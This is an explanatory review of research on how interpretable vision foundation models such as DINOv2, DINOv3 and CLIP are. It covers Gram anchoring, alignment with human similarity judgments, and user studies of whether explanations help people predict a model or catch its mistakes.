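Colin and colleagues call DINOv3 an encouraging exception among the foundation models, because its training explicitly promotes local features and people understood it fairly well. The training step in question is Gram anchoring. Siméoni and colleagues scale each patch vector to length 1 and collect the vectors of an image in a matrix X, so that XXᵀ contains the similarity of every pair of patches. The loss is

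$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \rVert_F^2,$$

where S is the network in training and G is an earlier version of it. Suppose a patch on a dog's ear had a similarity of 0.1 to a patch of grass in the earlier version, and further training has raised it to 0.6. That pair now adds 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 to the loss (the matrix lists each pair twice), which pushes the two patches apart again.

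Siméoni and colleagues switched this loss on only after a million training steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. In their best version, the earlier network processed images at double resolution, which gives smoother similarities. The segmentation score on ADE20K rose from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%, so keeping patches local barely reduced accuracy, at least in the largest model.

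But this probably doesn't explain how well people understood the Base-size DINOv3, which only imitated the large model and had no Gram anchoring of its own. The loss also preserves a different kind of locality from the one the Hoyer measure captures. A feature for blue sky that is active on half the picture would count as diffuse by the Hoyer measure, but Gram anchoring doesn't penalize it as long as the sky patches resemble each other and not the houses below.

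The published numbers don't fit the explanation either. Locality and plausibility have a correlation of 0.99, so the models must have almost the same relative positions on both measures. CLIP's plausibility is 0.266 and DINOv3's is 0.260, a large enough gap that CLIP's features must be more local on average, although nothing in CLIP's training rewards locality. DINOv2's plausibility is 0.259, so its features can't be much less local than DINOv3's.

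Gram anchoring may also work differently in models of different sizes. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) reports testing a version that uses an original DINO checkpoint as its reference. In a Base-size model, this version made patches considerably easier to match across views but had mixed effects on how much of the image's appearance they retained. In a Large model, the deeper layers retained more of the appearance, but matching did not consistently improve.

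### Which image is the odd one out?

Models that agreed more with people about which images are similar also tended to be more interpretable. Researchers usually measure this agreement with an odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and pick the one least like the other two. The THINGS dataset has 4.7 million such answers from 12,340 people, covering 1,854 objects.

To test a model, the researchers calculate how similar its vectors are for each pair of the three images, and treat the image outside the most similar pair as the model's choice. Suppose the images show a lizard, a dog and a leaf, and the similarities are 0.6 for lizard and leaf, 0.3 for lizard and dog, and 0.1 for dog and leaf. The model's odd one out is the dog, while most people would probably pick the leaf because the other two are animals. Random guessing matches people's answers a third of the time, and even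 a perfect model could match only about 67% because people often disagree with each other.

THINGS mostly tests coarse similarity between objects of quite different kinds, while the NIGHTS dataset tests fine similarity. *Beginning with You* (2025), which used NIGHTS to train a CLIP-style model, describes it as about 20,000 sets of a reference image and two synthetic variations, from which people chose the variation that looked more like the reference. Random guessing would therefore be right half the time, though the conference abstract by Colin and colleagues incorrectly gives the chance rate as a third.

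That abstract lists every model's scores on both datasets.

| Model | NIGHTS (fine) | THINGS (coarse) | THINGS rank | Localizability rank | Squared difference in ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 85.2 | 47.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 83.9 | 50.6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DINOv2 | 86.8 | 41.9 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| DINOv3 | 87.8 | 43.3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLIP | 83.5 | 50.7 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| SigLIP | 85.1 | 40.8 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

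Localizability correlated with the THINGS scores at 0.84 (p = 0.036) and with the NIGHTS scores at −0.41, which was not significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model is easier to understand if it groups things into the same broad categories as people, and that matching people on fine visual detail doesn't help.

The 0.84 is again Pearson's correlation. The squared differences in ranks add up to 8, so the rank correlation is 1 − 8/35 = 0.77, with a p-value of about 0.10. If DINOv3's localizability is rounded to 80, as in the abstract, the rank correlation falls to 0.60. Rescoring the clicks with HSIC gives a Pearson correlation of 0.77, which isn't significant either.

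For the writing task, the paper reports a correlation of 0.85 with THINGS for both plausibility and agreement. The published scores reproduce the plausibility figure but give 0.58 for agreement. The paper also reports identical figures for the two measures on another dataset, so someone may have copied one measure's numbers to the other.

The finding doesn't depend entirely on the two supervised models. Among the four foundation models alone, localizability still correlates with THINGS at 0.73, but only weakly with ImageNet accuracy. However, locality and coarse alignment must also correlate with each other, at around 0.8, and six models are too few to tell which of the two matters. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that such properties may vary together.

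### Two studies disagree about which models are human-like

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature*) introduced the Levels dataset to separate coarse from fine similarity. In it, 473 people picked the odd one out among three images from different categories (coarse), three from the same category (fine), or two from one class and one from another (class boundary).

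Colin and colleagues used Levels as a second test. Coarse alignment correlated with localizability at 0.71 and with plausibility at 0.60. The corresponding correlations were 0.20 and 0.26 for fine alignment, and 0.58 and 0.72 for class-boundary alignment. None of these is significant. The coarse correlations are higher than the fine ones, as with THINGS and NIGHTS, but plausibility correlates more strongly with class-boundary alignment than with coarse alignment.

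A more serious problem is that Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested models on THINGS, and their results are almost the reverse.

| Model | Localizability | THINGS, Colin and colleagues | THINGS, Muttenthaler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 47.5 | 39.3 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 50.6 | 34.9 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 41.9 | 51.2 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 40.8 | 43.2 |

For these four models, the correlation between localizability and coarse alignment is 0.99 with the first set of THINGS scores and −0.89 with the second. Part of the difference may come from the supervised models, since the two teams probably used different weights. But DINOv2's weights are public, and its two scores still differ by 9 points, so the choice of vectors and comparison method probably matters too. Until someone explains the difference, the claim that coarse alignment predicts interpretability is weakly supported.

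The two studies don't show a consistent relationship between alignment and capability either. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' tests, the smallest of three supervised transformers was the most closely aligned with people. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for low-level perception, measured with people's ratings of distorted images. Larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation, all of which usually raise accuracy, reduced alignment with people.

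A network may not need much capability to have human-like categories. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares two AlexNet-style networks, one trained to tell apart 64 very broad classes and the other the usual 1,000. The 64-class network agreed better with the THINGS judgments, and reducing the 1,000-class network's vectors to a few dimensions did not close the gap. If coarse alignment makes features easier to understand, people might find the 64-class network's features easier, but that would need a test with participants.

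### Fine-tuning DINOv2 on human judgments

All of these results come from comparing finished models. In their workshop study of three DINO-family models, Colin and colleagues came closer to an experiment by comparing DINOv2 with a version fine-tuned on NIGHTS. The developers of DreamSim, the similarity measure behind the Machine Interpretability Score, did the fine-tuning.

Training of this kind pulls the variation that people chose closer to the reference image than the other one. As *Beginning with You* writes it, the loss for one set of images is

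$$\max(0,\; m - \Delta d \cdot \bar{y}),$$

where Δd is the difference between the two variations' distances from the reference and ȳ is +1 or −1 depending on which one people chose. The loss is zero once the model agrees with people by at least the margin m.

The pointing task was the same as in the six-model study, and 119 of the 162 participants passed the checks.

| Model | NIGHTS alignment | ImageNet accuracy | Localizability |
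|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8 | 84.0% | 71.2 |
| DINOv3 | 87.8 | 83.9% | 78.1 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.5 | 77.0% | 86.8 |

The fine-tuned model was significantly easier to understand than both DINOv2 and DINOv3. Those two did not differ significantly from each other in this analysis, which is a reason to be cautious about treating DINOv3 as proof that a model can become easier to understand without a trade-off.

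This result conflicts with the six-model study, in which alignment on NIGHTS was not significantly related to interpretability, and the trend was negative if anything. One possible explanation is that the six models all scored between 83.5 and 87.8 on NIGHTS, a range too narrow to show much about what happens at 95.5. Adding the fine-tuned model to the other six changes the correlation between NIGHTS and localizability from −0.41 to 0.37, so the negative relationship was not well established.

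The fine-tuned model's features may also have been easier to point to because they were more local, and training on human judgments may be only one way to make them so. Colin and colleagues inspected these features and found them much more local than DINOv2's, and even than DINOv3's, but visually less rich. Researchers could test this explanation by fine-tuning DINOv2 on the same images with people's answers shuffled, then measuring the locality and THINGS alignment of both fine-tuned versions. The workshop study has no such control, and it reports locality only as an impression from looking at the features.

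The fine-tuned model lost 7 points of ImageNet accuracy. Colin and colleagues suggest this may be because its more local features use less of the surrounding scene. They also cite earlier work in which this kind of alignment made models better at estimating depth, counting objects and retrieving images, but worse at classifying natural photographs.

The loss is large enough to cancel DINOv2's advantage over a supervised model. After fine-tuning, DINOv2 had an accuracy of 77.0% and a localizability of 86.8, compared with 78.9% and 86.0 for the supervised ViT-B. On these two measures, a capable model that people found hard to understand became much like an ordinary classifier. This is the most direct evidence so far of a trade-off between capability and interpretability, although it comes from one model and one training method.

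### Alignment without the loss of accuracy

Muttenthaler and colleagues aligned models with coarse judgments instead, and performance on many tasks improved. They began with a large SigLIP model and learned a linear transformation of its image vectors that made its odd-one-out choices match people's more closely. This raised its THINGS score from 44.2% to 61.7%. They then used the adjusted model as a teacher to judge 10 million sets of three ImageNet images.

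For each set, the teacher gives a probability that each of the three pairs is the most similar:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ij}/\tau} + e^{S_{ik}/\tau} + e^{S_{jk}/\tau}},$$

where S is the similarity of two images and τ controls how decisive the probabilities are. The researchers fine-tuned other models to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving their weights far from the starting values. They call the method AligNet.

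The supervised ViT-B rose from 34.9% to 60.5% on THINGS, and DINOv2 from 51.2% to 62.1%. When the researchers repeated the process with the original SigLIP as teacher, without the human-aligned transformation, ViT-B still made about half of its gain, reaching 47.5%, so not all of its improvement came from human judgments. DINOv2 fell slightly to 49.5%, so its improvement seems to depend on the human data.

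Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested how well the models could classify images after seeing one labelled example of each class. Alignment improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and raised DINOv2's accuracy on a set of pet breeds to 2.7 times its previous level. The aligned models also did better when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images. They gained up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that models tend to get wrong.

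These tests measure how well a model generalizes from little or unusual data, so they aren't directly comparable with the 7-point loss from NIGHTS, which Colin and colleagues measured with a classifier trained on all of ImageNet. Still, they show that bringing a model closer to human judgments doesn't have to make it perform worse. The kind of judgment, the much larger number of examples and the penalty on changing the weights may each matter.

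The paper presents AligNet as a step towards more interpretable models, but its evidence concerns similarity judgments, not whether people can understand individual features. Colin and colleagues point out that research on alignment often uses similarity judgments as a stand-in for this understanding. Some human evidence supports the connection, but it comes from a statistical model of people's answers rather than a vision model. The researchers who collected the THINGS judgments built this model, then asked 20 people to name its dimensions and another 20 to place new images along them. Both groups did well, which was to be expected because the dimensions were derived from human answers.

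Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their aligned models, including versions of DINOv2, SigLIP and the supervised ViT-B. Running the pointing and writing tasks on each model before and after alignment would test directly whether human-like categories make features easier to understand, and whether alignment reduces accuracy.

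## From recognizing a feature to using an explanation

People usually want interpretable models so that they can predict what a model will answer on a new image, notice when it is wrong, find out that it relies on something irrelevant, or correct it. Someone who can point to a feature or describe it in a few words can't necessarily do any of these things. Researchers test these abilities with experiments about the model's final answers.

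### Measuring whether an explanation helps

The utility of an explanation is the difference it makes to people's accuracy on a task:

$$U = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}.$$

Suppose two groups try to predict a classifier's answers on 40 new photographs. The group that studied explanations gets 30 right, and the group that didn't gets 24. The utility is 75% − 60% = 15 percentage points. It can be negative if the explanations mislead people. If the task were to notice the classifier's mistakes, A would be the share of its answers that people rightly accept or reject. If the task were to correct those mistakes, A would be the share of people's final answers that are right.

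Simulatability is people's ability to predict a model's output. It is easy to overestimate for accurate models. If a classifier names 95% of birds correctly, an ornithologist who ignores the explanations and just names the birds will predict about 95% of its answers, so the explanations could add 5 points at most. A more capable model would also look easier to predict, even if nobody understood it any better. A good test therefore includes many images that the model gets wrong.

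### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran such tests with 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk, years before the six-model study. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new images. Some groups also saw heatmaps of the image regions that had mattered to each answer, made with one of six methods. The heatmaps appeared only during the study phase, so participants had to learn a rule rather than read the answer off the map. One group saw no heatmaps, and a control group saw maps of eye-catching regions, made without using the classifier.

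The researchers tried this in three settings, with about 240 people in each after screening:

- **Finding a bias.** A classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. It was wrong on half of the images, so recognizing the animals was little help in predicting its answers.
- **Learning an expert's strategy.** A classifier separated two families of plants by their leaves. The researchers chose families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape, so participants had to notice details such as veins.
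- **Understanding failures.** A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet separated kit foxes from red foxes, again with half of its answers wrong.

The table gives each method's utility in percentage points, averaged over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over no heatmap.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | +20.9* | +7.4 | −6.3 |
| Occlusion | +13.3* | +7.4 | −4.5 |
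| SmoothGrad | +12.4* | +9.8* | −4.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | +9.5 | +8.3* | −1.3 |
| Gradient × Input | +4.1 | +4.5 | −3.2 |
| Saliency | +4.0 | +9.6* | +0.1 |
| Control | −3.0 | +1.6 | −3.8 |
| *Accuracy without heatmaps* | *61.6%* | *75.2%* | *59.9%* |

Colin and colleagues divide the two accuracies instead of subtracting them, so Grad-CAM's 20.9 points appear in their paper as a utility of 1.34.

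Heatmaps helped most with the biased classifier, where a bright patch on the snow beside the husky reveals the bias. They also helped with the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes. The best method also depended on the task. Saliency was among the weakest for huskies and wolves but among the best for leaves.

The failure doesn't seem to be due to unfaithful heatmaps, since methods that scored higher on a standard test of faithfulness were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful. Usefulness was more closely related to how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The researchers concluded that heatmaps show where to look but not what to look for. For example, if the heatmaps for both foxes highlight the ears, a participant still doesn't know whether the classifier relies on their size, shape or colour.

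Features could in principle supply the "what". Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, repeated the test with explanations based on neurons in a classifier's final layer. To explain an answer, they added up the neurons' contributions, largest first, until the total was enough to reproduce that answer. For each of these neurons, they then searched for the part of the image that, when blurred, switched the neuron off, and showed people that part.

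The analysis covers 465 people. Compared with no explanation, accuracy rose by 17 points for huskies and wolves and by 9 for otters and beavers, but fell by 2 for the two foxes. Only the 17-point gain was statistically significant. For otters and beavers, people without explanations were already right 89% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. With CRAFT, an older method that also explains answers through visual concepts, accuracy was lower than with no explanation, by 8 points for huskies and wolves and by 7 for foxes. Showing people concepts instead of heatmaps is therefore not enough to make an explanation useful.

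### Noticing that an answer is wrong

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, mostly on models that identify bird species, and hid the species' names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. Two of the four explanation methods they tested produce heatmaps. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, are part-comparing networks of the kind Cynthia Rudin recommended.

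In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

People believed most of the wrong predictions, whichever explanation they saw. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions, but their data can't show how much, because every participant saw an explanation. They left out a comparison group without explanations because, with the names hidden, its members would have had nothing relevant to go on. But that group would have shown how often people accept a prediction by default. If that rate were 65%, Grad-CAM would have raised trust in wrong predictions by only about 2 percentage points.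 The table does show that people had trouble telling right predictions from wrong ones even with the explanations. With Grad-CAM, they believed right predictions only 5 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

In a harder task, participants saw four possible answers, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71% of the time when the model was right, but only 26% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. When the researchers instead asked which answer the model had chosen, people were right 54% of the time even on the images it got wrong, so they could often identify the model's answer without being able to tell that it was mistaken.

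*HIVE* may be unfair to the networks that compare parts. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants saw the matched parts without the activation values the model uses to weigh them. It also objects to the assumption that each piece of an explanation is interpretable on its own. But the full explanations might have been no easier to use. ProtoTree's decisions take up to ten steps, and Kim and colleagues showed people a simplified version because the full tree had overwhelmed participants in pilot studies.

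The clearest evidence that predicting a model and catching its mistakes are separate skills comes from outside vision. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Everyone got the same predictions, but some participants saw a formula with two inputs and others saw one with eight, and only some could see each input's weight.

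People were best at predicting the output of the two-input formula with visible weights, but they followed it no more closely than the other formulas when its predictions were good. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct the formula when it badly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This disadvantage nearly vanished when a note pointed out what was odd about the apartment. The visible weights had probably distracted people from the apartment itself, and an explanation full of clear visual features could do the same.

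### Foundation models and clinicians

All the image classifiers in these experiments learned from human labels, and the studies by Colin et al. and Kim et al. predate DINOv2, SigLIP and DINOv3. Few studies seem to have tested what people can do with explanations of models like these three, or of the foundation models that hospitals might use.

*Grad-ECLIP* (2025) tested whether heatmaps help people predict CLIP's choices. For each image, 34 participants guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher. They were right 67.6% of the time without explanations and 80.0% with a heatmap for each caption, a utility of 12.4 percentage points. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The gain amounts to 21 more correct answers out of 170, and participants always did the images without heatmaps first, so practice may have helped. The reported p-value of 0.032 fits a one-sided test, and the usual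 two-sided test would give about 0.066. Participants could also see the heatmaps while they answered, so they may have compared the two maps without learning anything they could apply to a new image.

Recent studies in pathology have mostly tested kinds of help other than explanations. For *iSight* (2026), eight pathologists interpreted images of stained tissue and could revise their answers after seeing the model's prediction. *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025) describes a system that finds similar slides. When four pathologists had five such slides to consult, their accuracy in grading liver cancers rose from between 44% and 56% to between 72% and 92%. Similar cases can help a doctor decide, but they don't explain how a model reached its own decision.

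*Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology* (2026) comes closer to explaining a foundation model. Four pathologists labelled synthetic images representing what the model had learned about each type of tissue or cancer. The images of distinct tissues kept recognizable structures, but those of similar-looking cancers were harder to tell apart, and the pathologists disagreed more about them. As with the foxes, the explanations were least clear where people would most need help. The study tested recognition, so it doesn't show whether the images improve diagnoses. For eye disease, *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2026) compares foundation models such as RETFound and EyeCLIP, but leaves testing their explanations with clinicians to future work.

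Larger clinical studies exist for medical AI more broadly. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) separated the effect of an AI's explanations from the effect of its predictions. The 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The gain was significant, but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

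*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review of studies with clinicians, reports less encouraging results for heatmaps. Clinicians often rate heatmaps as understandable and trustworthy, but in the more rigorous studies, heatmaps often don't improve clinicians' accuracy beyond what the prediction alone does. They may even make clinicians more likely to accept wrong predictions. The six-model study found a similar mismatch between confidence and understanding.

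### Do clear features make a clear decision?

None of these studies compared models whose features people understand well with models whose features they don't, so nobody knows whether the scores for pointing and describing predict how useful an explanation is.

One reason for doubt is that a decision combines many features. A linear classifier prefers class c to class k when

$$(b_c - b_k) + \sum_j (w_{cj} - w_{kj})\, z_j > 0,$$

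where $z_j$ is the activation of feature j, the w's are its weights for the two classes, and the b's are constants. Suppose the constants are equal and a classifier is choosing between a kit fox and a red fox. Large ears add 2.0 to the case for the kit fox and sandy ground adds 1.5. Reddish fur subtracts 1.8, a bushy tail 1.2 and a tuft of grass 0.8. The total is −0.3, so the answer is red fox. A participant could recognize all five features perfectly, go by the strongest one and predict the wrong fox. Real images can involve many more features, since the autoencoders in the six-model study allowed up to 38 on every patch.

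The apartment experiments show that this can happen even with familiar inputs, such as the number of bathrooms or the square footage. People who saw all eight inputs and their weights were the worst at predicting the formula's output.

A decision may not need that many features, though. Geng and colleagues found that the median number of neurons needed to reproduce an answer was one for ResNet-50, three for a supervised ViT-B, and four and seven for two newer architectures, ConvNeXt and Swin. A person could keep three features in mind. But a small set that reproduces the answer may leave out evidence that nearly changed it, so it is a better guide to what the model answered than to what it would answer on a slightly different image.

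The counterargument is that people who can't recognize the features can hardly follow how they combine. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) supports this with a study of 125 people. Three of the four groups ticked which concepts from a list they could see in a picture, and a computer used the ticks to calculate a score for each of four types of scene. The researchers used only pictures for which the correct ticks would lead to the model's answer, so any other answer had to come from mistakes in ticking. The ticks led to the model's answer only about 64% of the time.

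But the same study found that better recognition didn't always improve predictions. People spotted 72% of the concepts present when the list had 8 entries and 57% when it had 32, yet their predictions were about equally accurate, possibly because a longer list contains more overlapping clues, so a missed concept matters less. The fourth group saw example images for each type of scene instead of concepts and reached 60% accuracy in less time. With about 30 people per group and large differences between individuals, a gap of 4 points could easily be due to chance.

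These results suggest that we can infer more about an explanation's usefulness from a low feature score than from a high one. An explanation that lists DINOv2's features will probably not help people much if they can't point to or describe those features, but people who understand the supervised ViT-B's features may still be unable to predict its answers. A low score doesn't always rule out a useful explanation, though, because a heatmap was enough to reveal that a classifier was relying on snow.

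Researchers could test this directly by training a husky-and-wolf classifier on images with misleading backgrounds, on top of each of the six frozen models. For each model, one group of participants would study explanations built from its most important features, and another would study only its answers. Each model needs its own comparison group because some classifiers might be easier to predict without any explanation. Colin and colleagues put the cost of their test at about $50 per group, so the twelve groups would cost around $600. Six models would again be too few for a reliable correlation, but a large difference in utility between, say, ViT-B and DINOv2 would be informative.

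Even a useful explanation wouldn't show that a model is safe. In the six-model paper, Colin and colleagues warn that interpretability scores alone are not evidence of safety or reliability, since a model with understandable features may still fail on unfamiliar images or behave unpredictably in use. The husky classifier, for example, made mistakes because it relied on snow, a feature people recognize easily. Colin and colleagues recommend combining interpretability scores with tests of robustness, fairness, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and performance on the specific task. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of relying on interpretability for safety.
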